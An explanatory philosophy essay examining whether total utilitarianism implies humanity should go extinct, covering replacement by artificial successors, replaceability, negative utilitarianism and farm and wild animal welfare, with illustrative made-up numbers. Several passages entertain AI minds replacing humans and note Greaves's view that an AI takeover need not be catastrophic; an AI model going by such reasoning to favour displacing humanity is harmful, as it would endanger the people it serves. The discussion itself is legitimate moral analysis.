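# Does Utilitarianism Imply That Humanity Should Go Extinct?

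## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which morality is about making lives go as well as possible, counting everyone's life equally. Welfare, or well-being, is how good or bad a life is for the one who lives it. Philosophers typically mean the same thing by "utility". Total utilitarianism, the version that raises the question of extinction, is the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act yields a greater sum of welfare, with suffering subtracted.

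Under that definition, humans matter only because they have welfare, and anything else with welfare matters for the same reason. If a world without humans could hold more welfare than any world with them, total utilitarianism seems to imply that humanity should go extinct so that such a world can exist.

Knutsson (2019), in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, quotes Dale Jamieson's 1984 remark that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because it seemed to permit painlessly killing everyone alive, so long as equally happy people took their place. In more recent versions of the argument, the replacements are artificial minds. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics covering both humans and AIs, argues that a human life is fragile and takes a lot of resources to sustain, so if the same resources could support many more contented digital minds, utilitarian logic favours replacing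 ourselves. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary warning against utilitarians at AI companies, reaches the same conclusion from the theory's indifference to species. Both are the work of opponents, and the commentary recommends Eigenism as the alternative, so neither is a neutral source on what utilitarians believe. But the inference doesn't depend on them. Knutsson had already set out a version with sentient machines among the replacements, and the conclusion follows from the definition of the theory plus an assumption about the facts.

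### The four steps

The argument in its boldest form runs like this:

1. Humanity exists to maximise utility.
2. The greatest sum of utility may be reachable only if humanity ends.
3. So humanity's end would be right.
4. So humanity's end would carry no cost.

Step 1 overstates the theory. Total utilitarianism is a test for acts and assigns humanity no purpose. The argument still works after this correction, because the test for acts is enough to reach step 3, but the wording of step 1 affects how step 4 looks. Utilitarians think a person's welfare is good for its own sake, and good *for that person*. If humans were only equipment for producing utility, as a boiler is equipment for producing heat, nobody would have reason to miss them once something better came along, and step 4 would look obvious.

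The move from "may" in step 2 to "would" in step 3 is also invalid. The premise that the maximum *may* require humanity's end implies only that humanity's end *may* be right. The defensible version is that if the greatest available sum does require the end of humanity, then bringing about that end is right.

### The parts of utilitarianism that the steps use

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook co-written by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, breaks the theory into components, each of which has a role in the argument.

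*Judging acts by results.* Consequentialism is the view that one ought always to promote overall value. A consequentialist opposes breaking promises and killing because they usually have bad consequences, but does not count either as wrong in itself. Step 3 of the argument depends on consequentialism, because that step moves from "this outcome would be best" to "bringing it about would be right". Someone who thinks that people have a right not to be killed, whatever the results, can accept that a world of successors would be better and still deny that anyone may kill to create it.

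Step 3's use of "right" also depends on the maximising form of utilitarianism, in which the best available act is right and every other act is wrong. Many utilitarians now prefer a scalar form, in which there is only more or less moral reason to do something. For them, step 3 becomes the claim that we have most moral reason to choose humanity's end, which is about as troubling.

*Welfarism* is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Works of art, scientific knowledge and the survival of a species then matter only so far as they make somebody's life go better. Steps 1 and 2 assume welfarism, since they measure the outcome only by welfare. Step 4 depends on it even more, because if the existence of humanity had final value (value for its own sake), its end would be a loss even in a universe full of happy successors.

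*Adding up.* Utilitarians calculate the value of an outcome by adding up the value of the lives in it, so a benefit to five people counts five times as much as the same benefit to one. Preventing enough mild headaches can therefore outweigh saving a life. Total utilitarians also count new lives, so a world can improve either because existing people become happier or because more happy people come to exist. Step 2 depends on counting new lives, because otherwise the happiness of beings who don't yet exist could not outweigh the end of humanity. This is also why rival theories of population change the answer.

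Impartiality is the idea that a given quantity of welfare is equally valuable no matter whose it is. *Types of Utilitarianism* extends this across nationality, gender, place, time and species. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the material a mind runs on, arguing that a consistent utilitarian has no basis for favouring neurons over silicon as such. Step 2 depends on this when humanity's end is supposed to make room for artificial beings, but not when nothing follows humanity.

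Some critics object to impartiality. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery grants that utilitarianism implies we should be content to let an AI that successfully maximises value replace us, and that a definition of value with a special place for biological humans would be hard to justify. She still objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not have her relatives sterilised or killed to make room for smarter and kinder people.

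None of these components supplies the factual part of step 2, that artificial beings could have welfare and could have more of it than humans from the same resources. These are claims about minds and machines, so a total utilitarian can deny either one and reject the argument without giving up any part of the theory.

### Three ways for humanity to end

"Human extinction" can refer to different events. In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from *final extinction*, in which it also leaves no successors. *Empty extinction* is another name for final extinction. *Replacement* is terminal but not final extinction, because humans disappear but other beings with welfare (the *successors*) exist in their place.

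Replacement can be violent, if somebody kills living people to bring it about, or gradual, if humans stop having children and the last of them live out their lives. *Eigenism* describes a route with no open violence, in which people stand by while economic forces erode human influence. Gradual replacement can still be involuntary. Panickssery imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. By contrast, she finds slow change acceptable when each generation descends from the last and endorses the next.

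This example illustrates the comparison with made-up numbers, which are not forecasts. Populations are in billions, and each life has a score for its lifetime welfare, where a score of zero means the life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

| Option | Present people | Those who come after | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 at 60 | 90 humans at 60 | 6,000 |
| Gradual replacement | 10 at 60 | 200 successors at 80 | 16,600 |
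| Violent replacement | 10 at 30 | 200 successors at 80 | 16,300 |
| Empty extinction | 10 at 60 | nobody | 600 |

In Continue, the present generation contributes 600 (10 × 60) and future humans contribute 5,400 (90 × 60). Violent replacement cuts present people's lives short, which halves their lifetime welfare, so its total is 300 lower than that of Gradual replacement.

If all four options are available, total utilitarianism makes Gradual replacement right and the other three wrong, including Violent replacement. If Gradual replacement is unavailable, Violent replacement becomes the right act, because its total is 10,300 higher than Continue's. The killing is therefore wrong, on this theory, only when there is a better way to reach the same future. Many people find this the most disturbing feature of the argument, and changing the numbers doesn't remove it entirely, because any surplus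 over the other options is enough to make the killing right. Knutsson's cases show this. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with others, and the future sum comes out greater, possibly only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world destroyed was already free of suffering.

The successors' lives don't have to be better than ours, either, because the argument requires a larger sum of welfare, which a larger population can supply. With 200 billion successors, Gradual replacement has a higher total than Continue as soon as their average welfare exceeds 27, less than half the human score, because 200 × 27 equals the 5,400 that future humans would have contributed.

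The table leaves out an option that would beat all four. If 100 billion humans and 200 billion successors could both exist at the welfare levels given, the sum would be 22,000. Step 2 in effect claims that this option is unavailable, perhaps because whatever sustains the humans would produce more welfare if it went to successors. This substantial claim is easy to miss when the choice is presented as only between humans and machines.

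### Being right and costing nothing

Step 4 sounds like a restatement of step 3. It is a different conclusion, and whether it follows depends on what "cost" means.

Suppose "cost" means *net* cost, or how far an act falls short of the best alternative. Under total utilitarianism, the right act never has a net cost, because by definition no alternative is better. Step 4 then follows, but it adds nothing to that definition.

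In the ordinary sense, a cost is something of value that one gives up, even for something better. In this sense, step 4 is false in the example. Violent replacement takes 300 of welfare from people now alive, and both kinds of replacement give up the 5,400 that future humans would have had. A total utilitarian has to count that 5,400 as a loss to conclude that the successors' 16,000 outweighs it. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives an everyday example of such a trade-off: we let cars drive fast, knowing that more people will die in accidents than under an extremely low speed limit. One can think this policy right and still count the deaths as a cost. Similarly, Knutsson suggests that defenders of negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering, can call killing to reduce suffering regrettable but still the lesser evil.

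Getting from step 3 to a strong version of step 4 requires a further premise, usually called *replaceability*, that the loss of one life can be fully made up for by creating another at least as happy. It is unclear whether total utilitarians must accept this premise, since two outcomes can have the same total wellbeing without containing the same goods. Even replaceability wouldn't help in the case of Empty extinction, because nobody comes into existence to replace the lives lost. Anyone who claims that Empty extinction loses nothing of value must hold that the 90 billion missing human lives are no loss, which a total utilitarian must deny in the example.

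### Losing the future and losing the species

An *existential catastrophe* is, roughly, an event that destroys most of the value that the long-term future could have held. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why this is not the same as human extinction.

Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction would have to be premature to count as a catastrophe. Greaves argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if whatever takes over has the properties that make humans special, which she identifies as a high degree of sentience and of intelligence. Even a takeover by AI that feels nothing could avoid being a catastrophe if the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

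Humans can also survive while most of the value of their future is lost. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war from which advanced civilisation never recovers and a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime. If the 90 billion future humans in the example have a welfare level of 5 rather than 60, the species survives but the sum drops from 6,000 to 1,050, not far above Empty extinction. In Gradual replacement, by contrast, the species disappears but the sum nearly triples.

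According to AI Frontiers, the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to Earth-originating intelligent life in general and "hx-risk" for threats to humans in particular. The distinction matters for reading utilitarian authors because a person can work hard to prevent existential catastrophe without having a settled objection to the end of the human species. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people who both say they oppose human extinction may hold opposite views if one means *Homo sapiens* and the other includes any successors we might have.

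### Three families of views on extinction

Torres also separates *Going Extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *Being Extinct*, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short. People disagree about Being Extinct, and Torres sorts the possible positions into three families.

On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad. A catastrophe gets worse with each death but no worse after the last one, since no one remains to suffer from humanity's absence. Torres leans towards these views. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, a defender of an equivalence view would find nothing bad in the outcome. They would therefore not rank Empty extinction below Continue, given that present people fare equally well in both.

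*Further-loss views* add Being Extinct as a separate source of badness, often the larger one. On these views, the badness increases sharply at the last death because everything that would have come later is lost. Total utilitarianism is normally a further-loss view, and in the example the further loss is 5,400. Other further-loss views count losses that don't reduce to welfare, such as the end of art or of projects that take many generations to complete.

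According to *pro-extinctionist views*, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some defenders are pessimists who think life is not worth living, and others are radical environmentalists. Most still condemn killing people to bring about extinction. Torres also applies the label to people who want posthuman or artificial beings to replace our species, though many of them would reply that humanity, as they define it, lives on in its successors.

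Total utilitarianism's place in this scheme depends on which alternatives are compared. A total utilitarian choosing between Continue and Empty extinction is a further-loss theorist who regards the end of humanity as a disaster. But if the alternative to Continue is Gradual replacement, the same theory leads them to favour the end of *Homo sapiens* by a margin of 10,600.

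## What utilitarianism counts as lost when humanity ends

A total utilitarian can prefer Gradual replacement to Continue by 10,600 without claiming that nothing is lost when humanity is replaced. Step 4 adds that claim, which gets much of its appeal from step 1, the idea that humanity exists to maximise utility.

The theory is only a test for acts, though, and gives humanity no purpose that successors could serve better. Step 3 survives that correction.

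Step 4 is more doubtful. Critics often read something close to the purpose premise into utilitarianism, a reading that Chappell's *Value Receptacles* calls Utility Fundamentalism. If Bob is in agony, a Utility Fundamentalist wants to stop it so that the universe contains less agony, and the benefit to Bob is a side effect. Chappell prefers the view that agony is bad because it is bad for Bob. If both sides came to believe that some pain was good for Bob in itself, he argues, only the Utility Fundamentalist would still want to get rid of it for its own sake.

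The two views produce the same sums, so they agree about step 3. They disagree about step 4 because, if pleasure matters for the sake of the person who has it, people who die early lose something that mattered, no matter who comes after them.

### The deaths and the lost future

Utilitarians have traditionally ranked extinction among the worst things that could happen because people die early and, much more importantly, because nobody comes after them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. His reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand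 years old, so killing everyone could prevent almost all of civilised history.

The running example gives the same result on a much smaller scale. Suppose each war halves the lifetime welfare of the people it kills, as the killing does in Violent replacement, and the survivors of the 99% war rebuild, so that all 90 billion future humans still exist. Peace is then worth 6,000, the 99% war 5,703 and the 100% war 300. The first 9.9 billion deaths remove 297, while the last 100 million remove 5,403, about 18 times as much, nearly all of it in lives that never start. If the survivors could never restore the population, most of the loss would instead come with the first 9.9 billion deaths.

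Parfit attributes to classical utilitarians the claim, made by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that destroying mankind would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes". (People who care more about art, science and justice than about happiness can agree, he adds, for reasons of their own.)

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many human lives would be possible if civilisation spread beyond the Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. On the estimates he uses, advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. That would be enough to simulate about 10³⁸ human lives a century, so each second of delay in colonisation loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. A more cautious estimate, which allows only biological humans and puts ten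 billion around each star, still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives a second. Bostrom puts little weight on the exact figures and stresses that they are huge even on the cautious assumptions.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though delay also loses value. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years uses up only 1% of a future a billion years long. Cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point is therefore worth at least that much delay. According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, later writers typically use his phrase for what is lost by failing to expand, rather than by expanding late.

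Bostrom also considers just the loss to existing people. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote. That would be a very large disaster, but he compares its scale to that of poverty, hunger and disease. The deaths alone can't support Sidgwick's claim. On the utilitarian account, extinction is especially bad almost entirely because future people would never exist.

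Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that extinction can't harm people who never come to exist, since there is nobody to be worse off. Their absence makes the history of the world worse without making it worse for them. In the running example, the 300 that present people lose by being killed is a loss *to someone*, while the 5,400 is an impersonal loss. A total utilitarian adds the two on the same scale.

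### What happens to this case if somebody follows

If Parfit's 100% war were followed by 200 billion successors, each with a welfare of 80, instead of by nobody, the outcome would be worth 16,300, the same as Violent replacement. The 99% war would still be worth 5,703. A total utilitarian who had ranked the 100% war last by an enormous margin would then have to rank it first, ahead of peace, without any change in the theory. Parfit locates the utilitarian badness of the crime in "the vast reduction of the possible sum of happiness", and in this version the sum goes up. The deaths still count against the war, but they were always a smaller part of the loss than the happiness of future people.

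The same is true of Bostrom's argument. He defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential, which leaves open whether that life is human. His larger estimate counts minds running on computers and is about 10¹⁵ times the biological one. He calls these simulated lives human, and someone who accepts that description may see them as humanity's survival in another form. For anyone who doesn't, the largest numbers in the best-known utilitarian case against extinction come from the same kind of being that replaces us in the replacement argument.

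### Gross cost and net cost

Loss in the ordinary sense is gross loss. It doesn't subtract gains, so it can stay the same even when gains eliminate the net loss. Compared with Gradual replacement, Violent replacement loses 300 in both gross and net terms, because it brings no gains.

Suppose the violent route would leave room for five billion extra successors, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, perhaps because it frees resources sooner. They add 400, which raises the total for Violent replacement to 16,700. That is 100 more than Gradual replacement, so Violent replacement becomes the right act. The break-even point is 3.75 billion extra successors. The gross loss is still 300, because each of the ten billion people alive still loses half of a lifetime's welfare.

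Gains can exceed the losses from extinction even if no successors appear. Da Silva argues that large enough benefits to the present generation could make imminent extinction preferable to a very long future of good lives. In the running example, the ten billion people alive would need lifetime scores of 600 instead of 60 for Empty extinction to match Continue. Such lives are hard to imagine, but the arithmetic is sound. However, Da Silva describes the losses as "negated" by the benefits, when the arithmetic shows only that they can be outweighed. Chappell distinguishes outweighing a harm from cancelling it in a blog post, *equal vs identical value* (2009), where saying that a benefit outweighs a harm means judging that a real trade-off is worth making.

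Step 4 needs cancelling, which is why its defenders have to rely on replaceability.

### From farm animals to everyone alive

Philosophers developed the idea of replaceability in arguments about livestock. In *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, Delon traces it to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, who wrote in 1789 that the animals we eat are never the worse for being dead. Arguing against vegetarians a century later, the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, replied that it makes no sense to compare existence with non-existence, as Stephen did, because someone must exist before anything can be good or bad for him. Salt also noted that if the argument worked for pigs, it would have to work for people.

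The philosopher Peter Singer sided with Salt in 1975 but changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*, which came out in 1979. He reasoned that knowingly creating a miserable being seems bad, and that it is then hard to explain why creating a happy one isn't good. If creating a happy being is good, it can offset a death. In *Are animals*, McMahan (2025) sets out the resulting thesis that it can be permissible to painlessly kill an animal that lacks self-awareness, as long as one also creates another whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the first animal's life would have. By 1985 Singer had accepted that the thesis must also cover humans at a similar mental level, including newborn infants. He exempted persons, meaning beings aware of themselves as having a future.

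McMahan accepts a limited form of replaceability but thinks creating a life is a poor substitute for saving one. If we can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create a new person who will live to 60, the world gains 60 years of good life either way. Under total utilitarianism, the two choices are equally good if the years are equally good and nothing else differs. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reasons for each choice are equally strong, and most readers will probably agree.

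*Utilitarianism and the morality of killing* (Jamieson 1984) states the general version, called the Replacement Argument, in a passage that Knutsson quotes. This version drops Singer's exemption for persons and applies to everyone alive. In the running example, killing the present generation halfway through their lives subtracts 300 from the total, and adding five billion people at 60 restores it to 6,000. Because the total is unchanged, total utilitarians can't call the killing wrong, though they needn't call it required. Knutsson observes that the academic literature has barely mentioned this argument since 1984, while philosophers still cite the parallel objection to negative utilitarianism.

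Some utilitarians have tried to keep the theory but reject replaceability. *Against Animal Replaceability* does this by restricting what counts as a consequence. A new animal's life can compensate for a killing only if it is a consequence of that killing. But the new life results from killing and then breeding, and on this proposal the results of a sequence of acts are not consequences of any single act in it. This might help when a farmer decides separately to kill and to breed, but it helps less when a single act both destroys humanity and brings about its successors. A total utilitarian could also avoid the restriction by comparing whole plans instead of single acts.

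### Are people containers of welfare?

Singer wrote that on the total view, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles of something valuable, and "it does not matter if a receptacle gets broken" as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Critics have used this image ever since. If it describes sentient beings correctly, step 4 is right too.

Chappell first concedes in reply that one kind of utilitarian thinks this way. In his example, Connie the Consequentialist has enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people. Total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels as indifferent as someone choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks this is a deep moral mistake. We treat money as interchangeable because we want it only for what it can do, so Connie's indifference shows that she values each person only as a means to the total.

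Chappell argues that a utilitarian can avoid her mistake by holding that many separate things have final value: my welfare, yours, Bob's and Sally's. He calls this token-pluralistic utilitarianism. In the token-monistic kind, only the total has final value. A decent agent who held the pluralistic view would feel torn in Connie's position, because she would have a distinct and equally strong reason for each option. Chappell contrasts choosing between a great painting and an equally great sculpture, which means losing something irreplaceable either way, with choosing which foot to have massaged, which involves no such loss.

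The same difference appears in trade-offs between unequal amounts. Someone who spends $5 to get $10 has nothing to regret about the deal as a whole, but someone who harms one person to help another more still has something to regret for the first person's sake.

*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes an objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who doubts that the two views are distinct. He argues that total welfare is just everybody's individual welfare taken together, so it is unclear how anyone could value the total for its own sake and the parts only as means. The massage example seems to show how, since people can want pleasure in general without caring which foot it comes from. But if Lazar is right, the monistic view is a straw man, and the charge that utilitarians treat people as containers fails even without Chappell's argument.

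Either way, the reply refutes the strong form of step 4. Violent replacement cuts short the lives of ten billion people, and each is a separate loss that a successor's happiness does not undo.

Token pluralism does not change step 3. Connie still has to save somebody, and both choices remain right. If one of the two victims stood to gain slightly more, the pluralist would save that one, as the monist would. Chappell acknowledges that sensitivity to the difference between people need not affect verdicts about right action, and that critics may still think those verdicts wrong. In the running example, a token-pluralistic utilitarian and a token-monistic one would both carry out Violent replacement if they could add five billion successors. They would differ in character, since only the pluralist would regret the killing.

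Chappell admits that nobody can care about a merely possible person for that person's own sake, since there is no such person to care about. Concern for beings who may never exist has to be impersonal, so present people can matter individually in a way that merely proposed successors can't. One might conclude that present people's welfare should also count for more, which would change the utilitarian calculation. Chappell leaves that question open, but says that respect for separate persons doesn't require the extra weight.

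He also suggests a change that alters them directly. Death interrupts people's plans and projects, and a utilitarian could count this as a harm in addition to the lost happiness. That would explain why most of us would not want someone killed in their prime and replaced by a slightly happier person. Suppose this harm is 40 points per person in the running example. Present people are then 700 worse off under Violent replacement than under Gradual replacement, and five billion extra successors no longer make up for that, though nine billion would. The addition makes much less difference when Violent replacement is compared with Continue. Violent replacement was ahead by 10,300, so the extra harm would have to exceed 1,030 for each person killed to reverse the ranking, which is about 17 times the welfare of a complete human life at 60. The addition also counts for little against Gradual replacement,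 in which people live out their lives.

### The wish to go on living

Hedonistic utilitarians measure welfare by pleasure and suffering. Delon writes that on their view persons are replaceable too, although less easily than other sentient beings, because their lives are richer and their deaths have more side effects. Singer has since become a hedonist, but for many years he thought this replaceability was a strong reason to prefer preference utilitarianism, which measures welfare by whether people get what they want. A person usually wants to go on living, and killing her frustrates that desire, whereas an animal with no conception of its own future can't have the desire.

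The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a gap in this argument when he reviewed *Practical Ethics*. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire can't outweigh it too. The successors in the running example might want to go on living as much as we do, and there are 200 billion of them.

Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it achieves nothing. Nobody makes himself thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this "debit view", a new desire is a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. So even if 200 billion successors got everything they wanted, their satisfied preferences would do nothing to offset the deaths of ten billion people who wanted to live.

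McMahan objects that the debit view implies no life is worth starting. Everyone starts life without any desires, so if satisfying a new desire only returns us to zero, nobody's life can rise above zero, and a single frustrated desire takes it below. Singer saw this problem and added a second kind of value, independent of preferences, that includes pleasure and perhaps love, friendship and knowledge. These goods can make it permissible to have children even though every child will have some desires that go unsatisfied.

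But once such goods can outweigh frustrated desires, they can also outweigh the frustrated desire to go on living. One happy newcomer might not justify killing someone, but some number would, and a replacement on the scale of the running example would create 20 happy newcomers for each person killed. This problem is one of McMahan's reasons for rejecting utilitarianism altogether in favour of a moral constraint against killing, which he thinks only extreme circumstances could override.

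Singer could have blocked the trade by giving preferences absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness could outweigh one person's wish to live. McMahan points out that the same priority would make it wrong to have children, because every new person is bound to have some frustrated desires, which no amount of happiness could outweigh. A rule strict enough to forbid killing anyone for the sake of happier successors would therefore also forbid creating the next generation. If everyone obeyed it, humanity would end in Empty extinction without anyone being killed.

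## Extinction with no successors when suffering outweighs happiness

In the running example, empty extinction scores 5,400 less than Continue because the future people it prevents would have had good lives. If the future were going to contain more suffering than happiness, empty extinction would score higher than Continue, because an empty world has zero welfare from then on, while the future it prevents would have negative welfare.

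A utilitarian argument for human extinction that doesn't rely on successors must assume either that future suffering will outweigh happiness or that happiness has no moral weight. Philosophers started with the second assumption.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Negative utilitarianism, the view that we should aim only to minimise suffering, goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain and that we should demand the least avoidable suffering for all. Ord (2013) points out in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper proposed this as a principle for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Mogensen (2023) writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Popper later disowned the utilitarian reading of his remark.

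Ingemar Hedenius published the best-known objection in Swedish in 1955, against his own theory that goods can't make up for certain evils. R. N. Smart gave an English version in the journal *Mind* in 1958. He imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly, and asked whether a "benevolent world-exploder" who used it would be the saviour of mankind. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian must count using the weapon as an improvement.

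The objection applies even when life is good. Suppose the 100 billion lives in Continue contained no suffering except one mild headache. If humanity carries on, total suffering is slightly above zero. If everyone dies painlessly before the headache starts, it is zero. A negative utilitarian compares only these two totals, so on this view killing everyone is right, and raising every life from 60 to 6,000 would make no difference.

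Violence doesn't change the verdict unless there is a great deal of it. Suppose each life at 60 consists of 70 points of happiness and 10 of suffering, which gives Continue 1,000 points of suffering. Killing the present generation painlessly halfway through their lives leaves only 50, compared with the 100 they would suffer if they had no children and lived out their lives. A negative utilitarian therefore prefers the killing to the peaceful end, while a total utilitarian prefers the peaceful end by 600 to 300. If the only alternative were Continue, a negative utilitarian could accept a violent end that added as much as 950 points of suffering. Ord makes the same point when he writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". (A critic of Ord objects, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm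 Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, that his essay is misleading about both the theory and Popper.)

Mogensen points out that Smart's argument leaves out animals. Human extinction would minimise *human* suffering, but total suffering might still increase. Smart should arguably have said that negative utilitarianism favours the extinction of everything that can suffer.

### The same verdict from total utilitarianism

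Total utilitarians give happiness full weight, so the headache objection doesn't apply to them. But their view still favors destroying the world whenever future suffering would outweigh future happiness. J. J. C. Smart thought that only a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who saw sentient beings as mostly miserable, could reach this conclusion from classical utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that far less pessimism is enough, because the future could contain more suffering than happiness even if everyone now alive were happy.

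Suppose that every human life in the running example stays at 60, but future humans harm animals, mostly by farming them, enough to subtract 6,000 from the total. Future humans' own lives add 5,400, so the future sum is −600. The present generation contributes 600 in either case, which gives Continue a total of 0 and Empty extinction a total of 600. Total utilitarianism therefore favours Empty extinction, even though no human has a bad life.

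If the harm to animals were 10% smaller, at 5,400, the future sum would be zero and the two options would tie. Any further improvement would make human survival better. The margin is narrower still if the only way to end humanity is to kill the present generation halfway through their lives. Empty extinction is then worth 300, and a 5% fall in the harm to animals is enough for a tie.

### Whether the objection favours either theory

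Knutsson argues that the world-exploder objection is no reason to prefer total to negative utilitarianism, because similar objections to total utilitarianism are at least as persuasive. He also thinks the usual practical replies help both theories about equally.

Knutsson's claim is hard to defend for extinction with no successors. If killing everyone is painless and nobody follows, total utilitarians approve only when future suffering would be at least as great as future happiness. Negative utilitarians approve in all of those cases, and also when happiness would be greater. Knutsson warns that it is unclear what it means for a theory to approve of killing in "fewer" possible situations, since nobody has specified how to count them. But no counting is necessary when one set of situations contains the other. To offset the extra cases in which negative utilitarians approve, he needs the replacement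 cases, in which only total utilitarians approve of killing to make room for new beings who have both more happiness and more suffering.

Knutsson also separates the complaint that negative utilitarians would kill everyone from the complaint that they give suffering too much weight. We can test the second by removing the killing from the paradise case. Suppose everyone there freely decides to have no children, purely to prevent a descendant's headache. Most people would think this a terrible mistake. Total utilitarians don't have to endorse it, which is a reason to prefer their theory. Someone who objects to killing everyone for a better total, whatever the numbers, has to reject both theories, and Knutsson seems right on this narrower point.

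He adds that killing is easiest to defend when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an animal in pain or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Creating happy newcomers doesn't seem to him a good enough reason to kill. This may count against total utilitarians when there are successors, but when there are none, a total utilitarian who killed everyone would also be acting to prevent suffering.

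Knutsson's most radical defence of negative utilitarianism is that positive well-being doesn't exist. He reports that he has mainly felt relief at the high points of his life, and that he can't detect ever having had an experience above neutral. He concedes that people who disagree may just be labelling their experiences differently. If he is right, total utilitarians have no positive well-being to count, so they would have to agree with negative utilitarians about every case and condemn the paradise with the headache as well.

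### How bad the lives of farm animals are

The 6,000 in the example is invented, and estimates of the real figure vary widely. Knutsson reports how the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields scored the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Animal | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | 3 | −8 |
| Caged laying hens | −8 | −7 |
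| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |
| Dairy cattle | 4 | 0 |

They disagree most about chickens raised for meat, by far the most numerous animals in the table. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) puts their number at nearly 9 billion in the United States in 2007. The birds live for four to eight weeks. In one study, about 28% had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter, and 3.3% could hardly walk. But they have plenty of food and water, and Norwood and a co-author concluded that these farms don't cause large-scale suffering. Mogensen thinks this conclusion, if wrong, is probably not too far wrong. Knutsson, who has also studied the industry, finds Norwood's scores too optimistic.

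Suppose the future in the running example contains 750 billion of these chickens, about 83 years of American production at the 2007 rate. Suppose also that one point on the specialists' scale equals one point on ours. Given the same facts about the farms, Shields's score lowers the future sum by 6,000, to −600, while Norwood's raises it by 2,250, to 7,650.

Someone who can't decide between the two scores can use the expected sum, an average weighted by how likely each score is to be right. Extinction is then better only if they are more than about 93% confident in Shields's score. With ten times as many chickens, 34% would be enough. These figures depend on a point being worth the same for a bird that lives six weeks as for a person who lives 80 years. If a chicken's point were worth a tenth of a human's, 750 billion chickens would subtract only 600 on Shields's score, and human survival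 would be clearly better. Total utilitarians who share the same moral theory can therefore disagree about extinction because they convert chicken points to human points at different rates.

### What would remain after humanity

The example also assumes that the harm to animals stops when humans disappear. That is plausible for farming, but the example leaves out wild animals, which vastly outnumber humans. Mogensen cites a figure of 10,000 trillion for ants alone.

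Many species produce far more offspring than can survive. A cod may have a million young, and almost all of them die before they can reproduce. If a very short life that ends painfully is worse than no life, suffering may outweigh happiness in nature. Some researchers dispute this, and Mogensen notes that the youngest animals might be barely conscious when they die, so their lives might be only slightly bad.

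Whether wild animals' lives are good or bad affects the case for human survival, because we displace so many of them. Mogensen reports that the numbers of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over forty years. He thinks the usual total utilitarian case for human survival could be accused of anthropocentrism, since it counts the happy people who would never exist but ignores the animals who might live in their place. Our survival prevents happiness if those animals would have good lives, and suffering if they would have bad ones. If wild animals took over the land that humans left and their lives added up to −1,000, Empty extinction would fall from 600 to −400, below Continue's 0. If their lives instead added up to +1,000, Empty extinction would rise to 1,600.

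Knutsson lists further reasons why a negative utilitarian might want humanity to survive. Killing every sentient being on Earth might not end suffering permanently, because beings that suffer could evolve again. Humans are also the only animals that might one day deliberately reduce suffering in the wild. If we spread through space, we might reduce suffering elsewhere, or at least cause less of it than another civilisation that would otherwise settle there.

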